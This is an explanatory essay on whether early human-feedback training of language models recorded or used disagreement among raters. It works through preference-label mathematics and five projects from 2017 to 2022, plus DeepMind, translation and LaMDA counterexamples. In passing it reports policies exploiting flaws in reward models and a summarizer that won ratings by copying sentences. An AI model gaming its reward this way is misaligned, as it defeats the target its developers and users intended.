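# Whether training from human feedback used disagreement between raters before AI feedback arrived

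## How preference labels train a model, and what it would mean to use disagreement

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its output, whereas older methods needed a programmer to write down a reward in advance. It suits tasks in which people can recognise a good result more easily than they can define one, such as a helpful answer or a backflip by a simulated robot. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces its modern form to two groups that independently proposed learning from preferences in 2011. Christiano, Leike and colleagues made it work with deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Their contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and robot simulations, typically taking three to five seconds to say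 which was better. OpenAI then applied the method to text.

People who compare two pieces of text often disagree about which is better. Since late 2022, some developers have had a language model make the comparisons instead, and critics object that this discards the information in human disagreement. Testing that objection requires knowing whether earlier training used the disagreement, and to know that we first need to understand how preference labels train a model.

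### From two responses to a trained model

The standard example is InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built it from its language model GPT-3. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers before using preferences.

The developer samples two or more responses to a prompt from the model. A rater, a person paid to judge the responses, reads them and picks the best one. A prompt and its responses make up one comparison. To save effort, InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

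Next the developer trains a reward model on these choices. This second network takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. It is usually a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it until the responses raters preferred tend to score higher.

In the last step, the language model, now called the policy, generates responses to new prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty for moving away from the starting model limits how far the policy can exploit flaws in the scores. Raters play no part in this step, so their disagreements can affect the policy only through the reward model's scores.

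Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, trains the policy directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) shows that it keeps the same assumption about how scores relate to choices.

### The formula that links scores to choices

That assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to turn paired contests into a ranking. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses. Then

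P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The formula uses only the difference between the scores, called the reward margin. A margin of zero gives a probability of 50%, and adding ten points to every score doesn't change the probability. Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the odds of a win.

To fit the scores, the developer minimises a cross-entropy loss, a measure of how badly the predicted probabilities match the labels. For one comparison it is

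loss = −[ μ(A) · log P(A preferred) + μ(B) · log P(B preferred) ]

where μ is the label. A hard label names only the winner, so μ is 1 for one response and 0 for the other. A soft label gives each response a probability, say 0.7 and 0.3.

Suppose the reward model currently gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. The margin is 1.5, and the predicted probability that A wins is 0.82. The loss is 0.20 if the rater chose A and 1.70 if the rater chose B, in which case training changes the scores much more and narrows the margin. With a soft label of 0.7 for A, the loss is 0.65, and it reaches its minimum when the margin shrinks to about 0.85, where the predicted probability is 0.7. A single hard label has no such minimum, because a wider margin in favour of the winner always lowers the loss further.

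Preference training made limited use of soft labels from the start. When a contractor judged two clips equally good, Christiano and colleagues split the label evenly between them. This recorded one person's indecision rather than disagreement between people. They also assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the choice. Language-model projects have often discarded even the individual rater's uncertainty. Lambert, in the online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that the AI company Anthropic, in early work, let raters mark the strength of a preference on an eight-point scale, then reduced the answer to a winner and a loser for training.

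The 0.82 in the example could be the chance that one particular person, asked on some occasion, picks A, or it could be the vote share, the fraction of a population of raters who would pick A. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) spells out the second reading, in which each label is a random draw from the population. The formula is the same for both readings, and much of the dispute over disagreement depends on which one a given pipeline could support.

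### The claim under test

An AI labeler is a language model that judges comparisons in place of a human rater. AI labelers arrived in December 2022, when Anthropic published *Constitutional AI*, by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues. They had a model choose the less harmful of two responses using a short list of written principles, kept human labels for helpfulness, and left the rest of the pipeline mostly unchanged. *RLAIF* (2023), which extended the practice to summarization and helpful dialogue, credits them with introducing it.

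*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labeling, makes the broadest form of the objection, warning of an "algorithmic monoculture" in which one homogenised truth replaces diverse human perspectives. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes a narrower objection about written principles. It accepts that a single AI reviewer applies a principle more predictably than people, who tire and interpret words differently, but argues that their different interpretations could have covered edge cases that a single interpretation misses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) objects that the preferences in the trained model no longer trace back to any sample of people.

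These criticisms claim that AI labelers supply less variety than a pool of people, and that training made some use of that variety before AI labelers arrived. The second claim gets far less attention, and the critics' own material gives reason to doubt it. Munir and colleagues complain at length that conventional labeling already treats disagreement as noise and removes it by majority vote or statistical inference. Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, write that the major public preference datasets carry either one person's label or a single merged one. If they are right, the switch to AI labelers lost less than a simple contrast between many people and one machine would suggest.

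### Four things "using disagreement" can mean

Whether a pipeline used disagreement depends on what counts as using it. For example, ten raters might judge the same comparison, with seven preferring A and three preferring B.

1. Recording it. The dataset keeps all ten answers, ideally with a tag for who gave each. Training need not change at all, but a split that nobody recorded is gone for good, and a comparison with one rater has no split to record. The makers of HelpSteer2, a preference dataset from NVIDIA, first released only average scores and later added the individual ones.

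2. Using it to check or dismiss raters. The three who chose B lose marks for it. Raters who often differ from their colleagues, or from the researchers' own answers, get more instruction or no more work. Here disagreement serves as a sign of error, and acting on it leaves less of it in the data.

3. Putting it into the training target. The comparison enters training with a soft label of 0.7, or as ten separate hard labels, which comes to the same thing on average. Either way the target differs from that of a ten-to-nil vote. A majority vote would instead produce one hard label for A, and the three votes for B would disappear.

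4. Letting it change what the model is trained to do. The developer might train the model to ask the user a question when people split, build different versions for different groups, or give more weight to those whom a response affects most. A soft label does none of this by itself. A still scores higher than B, and training still pushes the policy towards A.

The list owes much to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), which separates the decisions about choosing raters, validating their answers and combining them. Coyne argues that the right choices depend on what the raters are there for. Some stand in for the designers, who lack the time to judge every case. Disagreement among these raters is mostly error, so it makes sense to check them against each other, and a hard label will usually do. Much the same is true of raters who supply evidence about a matter of fact. But if raters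 are there to show what a community thinks, their disagreement is part of what the label should record, and Coyne considers a yes-or-no label inappropriate. Raters can also have a say in their own right, like members of a small legislature. Here too, their work shouldn't be judged by whether they agree, though a majority vote may still be a fair way to settle the matter.

A pipeline that used disagreement only to check its raters did not necessarily fail at anything. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and the raters worked from their instructions. By that description, a dissenting rater had usually just misjudged what the researchers wanted. The criticism that disagreement was lost applies more strongly to developers who present their raters as a sample of humanity.

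### What an agreement rate implies about the vote

Few comparisons in the early language-model datasets had enough raters for a vote count. Developers can instead publish inter-rater agreement, the probability that two raters give the same answer to the same comparison, measured on the comparisons that several people judged. InstructGPT's training raters agreed 72.6% of the time, plus or minus 1.5 points.

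Such a figure converts into a vote share. If a share p of the population prefers A, two raters drawn at random both choose A with probability p² and both choose B with probability (1−p)². They agree with probability

p² + (1−p)²

| Vote share | Two raters agree |
|---|---|
| 100/0 | 100% |
| 95/5 | 90.5% |
| 90/10 | 82% |
| 84/16 | 73% |
| 70/30 | 58% |
| 60/40 | 52% |
| 50/50 | 50% |

If every comparison were equally contested, agreement of 73% would thus correspond to a vote of about 84 to 16. Two raters would disagree on 27% of comparisons, although only about 16% of raters would hold the minority view on any one. Agreement also changes little when votes are close to even, since an even split gives 50% agreement and a 60/40 split gives 52%.

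Raters who flipped coins would agree half the time, so statisticians often correct for chance with Cohen's kappa, which is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. If the two options win equally often, 73% agreement gives a kappa of (0.73 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.46. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.6 as the usual threshold for acceptable labels, and Ouyang and colleagues called their raters' agreement "quite high", but both assume that raters ought to agree.

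Raters disagree more on some comparisons than on others. Nearly all of them will choose a correct sum over an incorrect one, but they may split evenly between two competent poems. Liu and colleagues plotted estimated vote shares for four preference datasets and found mostly close calls in three and mostly clear ones in the fourth, though some of the estimates came from a reward model rather than counted votes. This mix affects how an agreement rate converts to a vote split. If raters were unanimous on 46% of comparisons and split evenly on the other 54%, agreement would again be 73%, but the average minority would be 27% of raters instead of 16%. Any mixture that yields 73% agreement has an average minority between 16% and 27%, so 84/16 is the low estimate of how many raters are in the minority.

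Agreement is also blind to the reason for a clash. Liu and colleagues model a rater who judges a comparison carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. For two such raters the agreement rate becomes

½ + 2η²(p − ½)²

When η is 1, this reduces to the earlier formula, and 73% agreement again means an 84/16 split among careful raters. But if everyone holds the same view, so that p is 1, agreement is also 73% when raters pay attention to 68% of comparisons and guess on the rest. The same agreement rate can therefore result from real differences of opinion or from guessing.

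They propose giving the same rater the same comparison twice. In the ideal case, careful raters would give the same answer both times whatever their values, while the inattentive raters in the example would do so only 84% of the time. The test cannot detect a rater who misreads the instructions the same way twice. It also does not address vague instructions, which Coyne suspects cause some of the low agreement in the field because some raters told to reward what is "helpful" apply their own standard while others guess at the company's.

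Some evidence suggests that carelessness accounts for the smaller share of disagreement. In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, the researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, even though they had every reason to pay attention. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined disagreements in two later datasets by hand and linked over 75% of them to factors such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. They inferred those causes from the text, without asking the raters, and agreed only moderately with each other on the classifications (a kappa of just under 0.6). Neither finding establishes how much of the disagreement in InstructGPT came from carelessness, and the 16% minority there could still include a good deal of guessing.

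## How many people judged each comparison in the early datasets

In each of the five projects that set the pattern for preference training between 2017 and 2022, usually only one rater judged each comparison. Three of the projects also had an overlap set, a smaller group of comparisons that several raters judged, which the researchers used mostly to measure agreement and monitor the raters. The five projects shared methods and some authors. Paul Christiano is an author of the first four, all from OpenAI (the first jointly with DeepMind), and Dario Amodei is an author of the first three and the fifth, which came from Anthropic.

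### Robots, Atari games and disagreement between models

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (Christiano et al., 2017) reports no repeated judgments and no rate of agreement between contractors. Contractors judged whatever pairs of clips the server sent them, choosing the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". The software discarded every "can't tell" and stored each remaining answer as two clips and a label, without the contractor's name. A robot task used 700 answers and an Atari game used 5,500.

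The researchers could have afforded to have more than one person judge each comparison. They estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. But one of their aims was to show how little feedback the method needs, and their instructions already resolved most of the disagreements people might have had. For a hopping robot, the better clip was the one where it moved further to the right, with height as the tiebreaker, so if two contractors gave different answers, one of them had probably misjudged the distance.

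Christiano and colleagues treated differences between raters as a possible defect. On most of the Atari games, human labels worked about as well as labels computed from the game's true score, or slightly worse. The researchers suggested that contractors had made mistakes, had been inconsistent with one another or had worked at uneven rates. They hoped that a better outsourcing process would fix the inconsistency and the uneven pace. They assumed the same 10% chance of a random answer for every contractor, so this figure couldn't identify a careless one.

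The researchers used disagreement between reward models, rather than between raters, to choose which clips the contractors saw. They trained three of these models, which they called reward predictors, each on a different random resampling of the same labels. They then drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, had each predictor estimate which clip a person would prefer, and sent the contractors the pairs on which the estimates varied most.

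Suppose the three predictors estimate a 90%, 50% and 10% chance that A wins for one pair of clips, and all estimate 50% for another. The average is the same, but only the first pair goes to a contractor. Scattered estimates usually mean that the predictors have seen too few labels for similar clips. If contractors had already judged hundreds of similar pairs and split evenly, all three estimates would be near 50%, so this well-documented disagreement would make the method less likely to select the pair. The technique had mixed results even for choosing informative pairs, and in some tasks it did worse than random selection.

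### Five opinions on one query in twenty

Text gave raters more to disagree about. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Freelancers working through Scale AI, a data-labeling company, picked the best of four candidate responses each time.

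The researchers gave 5% of these queries to five raters each to estimate how often raters agreed. In every 100 queries, 95 produced one label each and the other five produced 25 in total, so about a fifth of all labels came from queries with five raters. For a summarizer trained on 60,000 labels, the labels would have come from about 50,000 queries, 2,500 of which had five labels each.

Two raters picked the same response out of four 38% of the time for cheerful continuations and 46% of the time for Reddit summaries. These figures look worse beside InstructGPT's 73% than they are, because that figure is for agreement on two options, where random picking produces 50% agreement instead of 25%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is 0.17 for continuations, 0.28 for summaries and 0.46 for InstructGPT. If every query had one favourite and the other three responses shared the remaining votes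 equally, the favourite would have won about 56% of the vote for continuations and 65% for summaries. The remaining 35% to 44% is a far larger minority than the 16% that the same kind of estimate gives for InstructGPT.

Two of the authors also labeled 100 queries from the overlap set for each of the two tasks. They agreed with each other 62% and 61% of the time, and with the raters 44% of the time on continuations and 38% on summaries. These numbers come from the appendix. The main text gives 38% and 46% for agreement between authors and raters, but the appendix is probably right because it lists every pairing with its margin of error. On summaries, raters agreed with one another more often than with the authors. The margins are about five points, so the difference could be chance, but it fits what went wrong with the model.

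Raters preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones on 96% of Reddit posts, a result the authors called worrisome. The model mostly copied whole sentences from the post. The authors suspected that some raters checked for copying because it is a quick way to confirm a summary's accuracy. By the authors' standard, a large majority of the raters had agreed on the wrong answer.

Ziegler and colleagues very likely trained on the repeated labels, though they don't say so outright. They state that their label counts include the repeats, and elsewhere describe the reported number as the labels "we actually use". They also added the labels from their validation queries to the training set. If they did train on the repeats, a query on which five raters split three to two would have entered training as five hard labels, which has the same effect as a soft label of 0.6 and 0.4 with five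 times the usual weight. Disagreement would then have affected the training target on 5% of queries, as a by-product of measuring agreement.

The researchers had more raters judge each comparison when they tested finished models. To compare two summarizers, they asked three raters about each of 1,024 articles and counted the model that the majority preferred as the winner for that article, so a two-to-one vote counted the same as a unanimous one. They ran eleven such pairings on each of two datasets, for a total of about 67,600 judgments, more than they used to train any single summarizer.

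Scale AI used agreement between raters to screen its freelancers. It first trained a few trusted raters, had them label a large batch of queries, and kept those on which several of them agreed. It then mixed these queries into the freelancers' work as hidden tests and dropped people who did badly. Freelancers could give unusual answers to contested queries without penalty, because those queries were never used as tests, but they were still judged against the trusted raters' shared taste on the others.

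Ziegler and colleagues considered collecting more labels and averaging them, but thought this would leave many of the practical problems in place. Raters often had to choose between four summaries that were each flawed in a different way, and honest people, including the researchers themselves, weighed the flaws differently. This disagreement also made careless raters hard to detect. The researchers preferred to change the question by asking raters to describe what was wrong with a summary or suggest a correction. Two raters who disagreed about the most important problem might still each accept that the other had found a real one.

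This is a good argument if the aim is to improve summaries, and written criticism may preserve more of each rater's view than a vote would. But even when raters agree on a list of flaws, someone has to decide which flaw is worse, and how much accuracy matters compared with coverage is partly a matter of taste. Under this proposal, whoever turned the comments into a reward would make that decision instead of the raters.

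### One label each, for throughput

In OpenAI's next project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tried to close the gap between raters and researchers. They used Reddit posts again but supervised the raters much more closely. They defined the task as producing summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", and hired raters because they didn't have time to make all the comparisons themselves. In Coyne's terms, these raters stood in for the designers, so the researchers had a reason to treat dissent as error.

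The researchers began by comparing summaries themselves, and discussed their disagreements with a few early raters before writing the instructions. New raters worked through a shared practice set, and for some comparisons they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only raters who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on. During the main collection, the researchers ran a chat room and office hours, occasionally discussed disagreements with raters over video calls, and fired the lowest performers.

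Most comparisons went to a single rater. About 10–20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool. The researchers used the overlapping answers as "crude measures of quality" and showed raters where they had differed. In a dataset of about 65,000 labels, 6,500 to 13,000 would come from the pool.

These answers apparently stayed in the training data. Stiennon and colleagues trained each reward model on all the labels collected so far, and they calculated agreement between raters within the training corpus. When raters split on a shared comparison, the reward model would have received both answers as hard labels, so some disagreement again entered the training target without anyone having planned it.

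Raters in the training corpus agreed with each other 72% of the time. On the comparisons with enough repeated labels, the most common answer from three raters matched the researchers' own choice 77% of the time, up from 72% for a single rater. The researchers nevertheless kept to one label per comparison "in order to maximize label throughput". Three labels each would have cut the dataset to about 22,000 comparisons. Their scaling experiments suggest that this would have made the reward model less accurate, since each doubling of the data raised its accuracy by about 1.1 points.

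The gain from 72% to 77% was also smaller than independent votes would produce. If three raters each had an independent 72% chance of matching the researchers on every comparison, their majority would match 81% of the time. The shortfall suggests that raters tended to disagree with the researchers on the same comparisons, where another vote helps less. Some of those comparisons were probably just hard, and on others the raters may have shared a view that the researchers did not.

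Raters marked their preference on a nine-point scale, from certain that A was better to certain that B was better. The researchers labeled some of the same comparisons and calculated, for each rater, the confidence level above which that rater's answers should match the researchers' 80% of the time. A separate threshold for each rater makes sense because people use such scales differently, and one person's mild preference can be as reliable as another's strong one.

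They used the thresholds to remove low-confidence comparisons from the validation set, which they held out to test candidate reward models. They trained three to ten versions of each model from different random starting points and kept the one that best predicted the remaining answers, so close calls did not affect which version they kept. Training itself ignored the scale and used only the winner of each comparison, so a barely perceptible preference counted as much as a certain one.

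The researchers also tried removing doubtful labels from the training data, and this generally made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels improved the model less than high-confidence ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Removing the labels of the raters with the poorest agreement didn't help either. So although raters could lose the job for disagreeing too often, their existing labels were still worth training on.

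Raters agreed less often when the summaries they were comparing were better. When both summaries came from a model trained only to imitate human-written ones, two raters agreed about 70% of the time. When both came from the model trained on human feedback, agreement fell to 60%, give or take six points. By the conversion used earlier, 60% agreement corresponds to a vote of roughly 73 to 27 if every comparison is equally contested.

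Stiennon and colleagues print in full one comparison that divided the raters. In the post, a bride-to-be is anxious about shopping for a dress with her future mother-in-law and is having trouble with her bridesmaids. One summary covers both problems but includes the false claim that she is unsure whether to try on dresses at all. The other is accurate but covers only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four raters preferred the first summary and three preferred the second. The instructions listed capturing the essence of a post above accuracy, but stated that there were no "hard and fast rules" for trading one quality against another.

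The researchers chose this example from ten contested ones to illustrate the trade-off. It shows that examining the overlap set could reveal where reasonable people weighed things differently. A reward model trained on the seven answers would have learned only that the two summaries were about equally good.

Two further results suggest that much of the disagreement in this project did not come from differences of principle. The researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time when they judged separately, and about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Some of that increase may be due to politeness or persuasion, but people who talk through a comparison also notice errors they had missed. On one set of summaries, the combined vote of at least three raters matched a researcher's choice 84% of the time, more often than another researcher's choice did. One would expect this if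 individual judgments varied around a standard that raters and researchers largely shared.

### The same routine on more contested ground

Stiennon and colleagues warned that their approach might not carry over to other tasks. They wrote that where people disagree about what a model should do, researchers' labels are probably the wrong gold standard, and developers should hire raters from the groups the technology affects. InstructGPT, two years later, was much closer to a task where people disagree. Most of its prompts came from OpenAI's customers. About 46% of those asked for generated text such as stories, 12% were open questions and 11% called for brainstorming. The rest included chat, rewriting, summaries and classification. Contractors tagged about 7% of the prompts used for reward-model training as sensitive, about 8% as asking for opinions and 1% as asking for a moral judgment.

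Ouyang and colleagues kept the earlier routine anyway, and added a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model responses, and the researchers compared the results with their own, using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on each task. OpenAI's researchers had agreed with one another about summaries slightly less often than that. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts and said which cultural groups they felt able to recognise offensive speech for. The researchers wanted a team alert to the preferences of different groups, but they also selected people who shared their own judgments.

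It isn't clear that the screening made the raters agree more often. Raters who passed agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group from the same vendors, who took no screening test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. The two groups may have judged different material, so the two rates are only loosely comparable.

Ouyang and colleagues had only one rater judge most comparisons, "for cost reasons". The number of pairs in the dataset can suggest that more people took part, because a single contractor who ranked nine responses produced 36 pairs. These pairs were so closely related that the reward model overfitted when the researchers shuffled them together as separate data points, so they processed all the pairs from one prompt together instead. The labeling screen encouraged raters to mark responses of similar quality as tied, but the researchers dropped the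 ties before training.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" tested whether the reward model had learned the preferences of particular raters. Each model was trained on four of five groups of raters and tested on the fifth, with each group held out once. The models predicted 72.4% of choices by raters they had trained on and 69.6% of choices by the held-out group. Given how often these raters agreed, a model that always predicted the majority's choice would score between 73% and 84%.

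The drop of about three points suggests that most of what the models learned was common to the whole team. But the team had about 40 members, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and all of them had passed the same screening. The test can't show how well the models would have predicted the preferences of people OpenAI had not hired.

Ouyang and colleagues listed having too few examples with several labels as a limitation, and described how a pipeline could use disagreement between raters. Several labels per example, they wrote, could reveal where contractors disagree and "where a single model is unlikely to align to all of them". They added that the average preference may be the wrong target in such cases. For instance, when a text mainly affects a minority group, developers might give more weight to raters from that group.

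### Crowdworkers with no answer key

Anthropic supervised its raters much less. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with a language model that offered two responses at every turn. In some conversations they asked for help and chose the better response, while in others they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful one. The data came in three batches totalling about 162,000 comparisons, with around four in a typical conversation.

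This set-up implies one label per comparison. The person who chose a response had also written the question, and the conversation continued from the chosen response, so a second rater would have had to judge a response in someone else's conversation. This arrangement has an advantage over InstructGPT's, in which raters had to guess what a customer wanted, but it produces no second label to compare with the first.

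Bai and colleagues mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and did not filter them by agreement. Instead, they spot-checked the crowdworkers' writing, assuming that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge well. They hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

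Of the five projects, this one gave raters the most freedom to apply their own values, but the researchers found that roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. Raters never voted on a comparison, so one person's judgment could offset another's only when the reward model was trained on their judgments from different conversations.

Bai and colleagues found that researchers and crowdworkers agreed on about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons, which they called poor compared with OpenAI's results. They suspected that the sample was unrepresentative because their reward model also scored several points lower on it than on the full test set.

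The 63% agreement rate doesn't convert neatly into a vote share, because it compares researchers with crowdworkers. Agreement would be 63% if every researcher preferred A and 37% of crowdworkers preferred B. It would also be about 63% if both groups split 75 to 25 in the same direction, and then the crowdworkers' minority would be 25%.

The researchers also left out every comparison on which a crowdworker had marked the weakest level of preference, which removed some of the evidence that a choice had been close.

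As in the 2017 project, Bai and colleagues compared models with each other. They split their data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a policy against one reward model while scoring it with the other. When the scores diverged, they concluded that the policy was exploiting flaws in the reward model it had trained against. Both reward models were trained on judgments from the same pool of people, so the gap between their scores did not measure how much those people disagreed.

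### The five projects against the four kinds of use

The table uses the four meanings of "using disagreement" set out earlier. Disagreement counts as recorded only where several people judged the same comparison. A 50/50 label that marks one person's tie does not count as disagreement in the training target.

| Project | Raters per comparison | Recorded | Used to check raters | In the training target | Changed what the model was trained to do |
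|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots and Atari games (2017) | One, as far as reported | No | No | No | No |
| GPT-2 (2019) | One for 95% of queries, five for 5% | On the 5% | Yes, through test questions on which trusted raters agreed | Very likely, on the 5% | No |
| Reddit summaries (2020) | Usually one | On the shared pool | Yes, through feedback, hiring and firing | Apparently, on the shared pool | No |
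| InstructGPT (2022) | Mostly one | On some comparisons | Yes, by screening candidates against researchers' answers | Not reported | No, but suggested as an improvement |
| Anthropic's assistant (2022) | One, by design | No | No, spot-checked their writing instead | No | No |

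## Projects before December 2022 that did use several raters' views

In November 2022, a month before Anthropic published *Constitutional AI*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues at DeepMind published *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. They had a language model read several people's opinions on a political question and write a statement they could all accept, a method that depended on people disagreeing. It is the clearest counterexample to the claim that human-feedback training never used disagreement between raters.

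### A separate prediction for each person

Participants worked in groups of four or five on questions that people in the UK disagree about, such as whether to renationalise the railways. Each wrote a short opinion, and a version of Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model, drafted candidate statements based on the group's opinions. Everyone in the group then rated each candidate from 1 to 7 for agreement, and separately for quality. The researchers therefore had several people's ratings of the same text, along with each person's written opinion.

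During training, each participant rated six candidates, which gives up to 15 pairs per person. The researchers discarded pairs whose agreement ratings differed by one point or less, such as "agree" and "strongly agree", which left 10,434 pairs.

They trained a reward model on these pairs with the usual cross-entropy loss, but gave it the written opinion of the person who had rated the statement, as well as the question and the statement itself.

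Suppose one participant wants a sugar tax and prefers statement A, while another opposes the tax and prefers statement B. In a standard reward model, the two labels push the difference between the statements' scores in opposite directions, so it ends up near zero. If the model also receives each participant's opinion as input, it can learn to score A higher for the first person and B higher for the second.

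The next step combined the individual scores into one score for the group. Bakker and colleagues used a social welfare function, a formula from economics that turns individual utilities into a measure of collective welfare. For scores u₁ to uₙ it is

W = [ (u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n ]^(1/(1−α))

where α sets how much the formula favours the least satisfied people. At α = 0 it gives the ordinary mean, which the researchers call utilitarian. As α goes to infinity it approaches the lowest individual score, a rule they call Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls. At α = 1, where the expression above is undefined, they use the geometric mean. The choice can change which statement wins, as in this invented example with four people:

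| Statement | Predicted scores | Mean | Geometric mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6, 6, 6, 2 | 5.00 | 4.56 | 2 |
| Y | 5, 5, 5, 4 | 4.75 | 4.73 | 4 |

The utilitarian rule picks X despite one person's strong objection. The other two pick Y.

To answer a new question, the language model drafted 16 statements, the reward model scored every draft for every participant, and the system showed the group the draft with the highest welfare. Bakker and colleagues fine-tuned the language model on statements that participants had rated as good quality, rather than training it directly to raise welfare. They deliberately ignored agreement at that stage so that the drafts would take varied positions. Individual preferences mainly affected which draft the system chose.

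The study involved 3,211 people in 746 groups and cost about £46,000. The researchers kept the ratings of 1,028 of the 1,524 participants who contributed training data. Participants had rated each statement twice, and the researchers excluded those whose two sets of ratings didn't match well enough. This is essentially the repeat test that Liu and colleagues later proposed for separating carelessness from real differences of opinion. It checked only whether people were consistent with themselves, unlike the screening for InstructGPT, which required candidates to agree with OpenAI's researchers.

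### What the individual predictions achieved

In the main evaluation, about half of the questions divided groups of five, meaning that at least one member took the opposite side from the others. On those questions, the whole group at least somewhat agreed with the full system's statement 40.8% of the time, compared with 31.9% for the same fine-tuned model without the selection step and 33.8% for Chinchilla with only written instructions. Fine-tuning for quality thus did not increase unanimity, and the gain came from choosing among drafts. The margins of error overlap slightly, and Bakker and colleagues acknowledge that the selected statements may also have been better written in general.

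To test whether the statements suited these particular people, they silently left out one or two of the five opinions for some statements. Participants whose opinions were missing gave agreement ratings 0.47 points lower than the others, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.21 to 0.73. Quality ratings differed by only 0.10 points, which could be chance. The participants' own views clearly affected the result, but the test doesn't isolate the reward model's contribution because the language model hadn't seen the missing opinions either.

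The statements could still favor a majority's view. When a group discussed banning smoking in the home, three of the four members opposed a ban, and the system wrote a statement against it. The fourth, who wanted smoking banned everywhere, somewhat disagreed with the statement.

Changing the welfare function made no reliable difference to the satisfaction of the groups or of their least satisfied members. Bakker and colleagues suggest that the utilitarian rule already helped dissenters so much that the other rules could add little. The way they trained the reward model may also have contributed. Each training pair compares two ratings by the same person, so adding ten points to all the scores for one opinion would leave the loss unchanged. The data therefore can't establish whether a score of 4 for one person means less satisfaction than a 5 for another. As a result, ranking drafts by their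 lowest score could protect the wrong person. Ranking by the mean avoids this problem because the extra points would raise every draft equally. The researchers assumed that scores were comparable between people "for simplicity".

### Vote shares in machine translation

A much smaller project had used vote shares in its training target four years earlier. For *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler asked university students to judge German-to-English translations of TED talks. Sixteen students scored 800 translations on a five-point scale, and 14 others compared the same translations in 400 pairs.

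For the pairs, they trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on soft labels, each set to the fraction of raters who preferred that translation.

Some students gave generous five-point scores and others gave strict ones, so the researchers put each student's scores on a common scale, then averaged them across students. A translation that everyone thought mediocre could get the same target as one that half the students loved and half disliked.

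Training on the averaged scores improved the translation system by 1.1 points on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with a reference translation, compared with 0.8 for the vote shares. The two groups of students had answered different kinds of question, so this doesn't show that keeping the spread of votes was harmful. Still, the result gave other developers little reason to copy the earliest clear use of vote shares.

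Kreutzer and colleagues were mainly interested in reliability, and they also gave their student raters some items twice. They measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. When students judged pairs, alpha was 0.24 between different students but averaged 0.51 between the same student's first and second answers. If the students had shared a single view and only made random mistakes, the two figures should have been similar. The gap suggests that some of the disagreement reflected lasting differences between people, although remembering an earlier answer could also make someone look consistent.

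The researchers then tried keeping only the most self-consistent raters, eight of the 16 who gave scores and five of the 14 who compared pairs. This made the reward model slightly better for scores and slightly worse for pairs.

### Several votes, one label

Google collected several judgments of each response on a far larger scale, then reduced them to a majority. For the dialogue model described in *LaMDA* (2022), crowdworkers rated single responses instead of comparing two. Five people judged whether each response was sensible, specific and interesting, and it counted as having a quality if at least three answered "yes". Three people judged safety, and a response passed if at least two found no violation of each safety objective.

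The researchers trained LaMDA to predict these yes-or-no labels, then used its predictions to filter and rank its own responses. The quality data covered 121,000 turns of conversation. If half came from the model, Google gathered about 300,000 answers on sensibleness alone, so it had already paid for the vote counts it dropped. For the safety labels, it sought a demographically diverse set of crowdworkers, but one objection from three raters still wasn't enough to fail a response.

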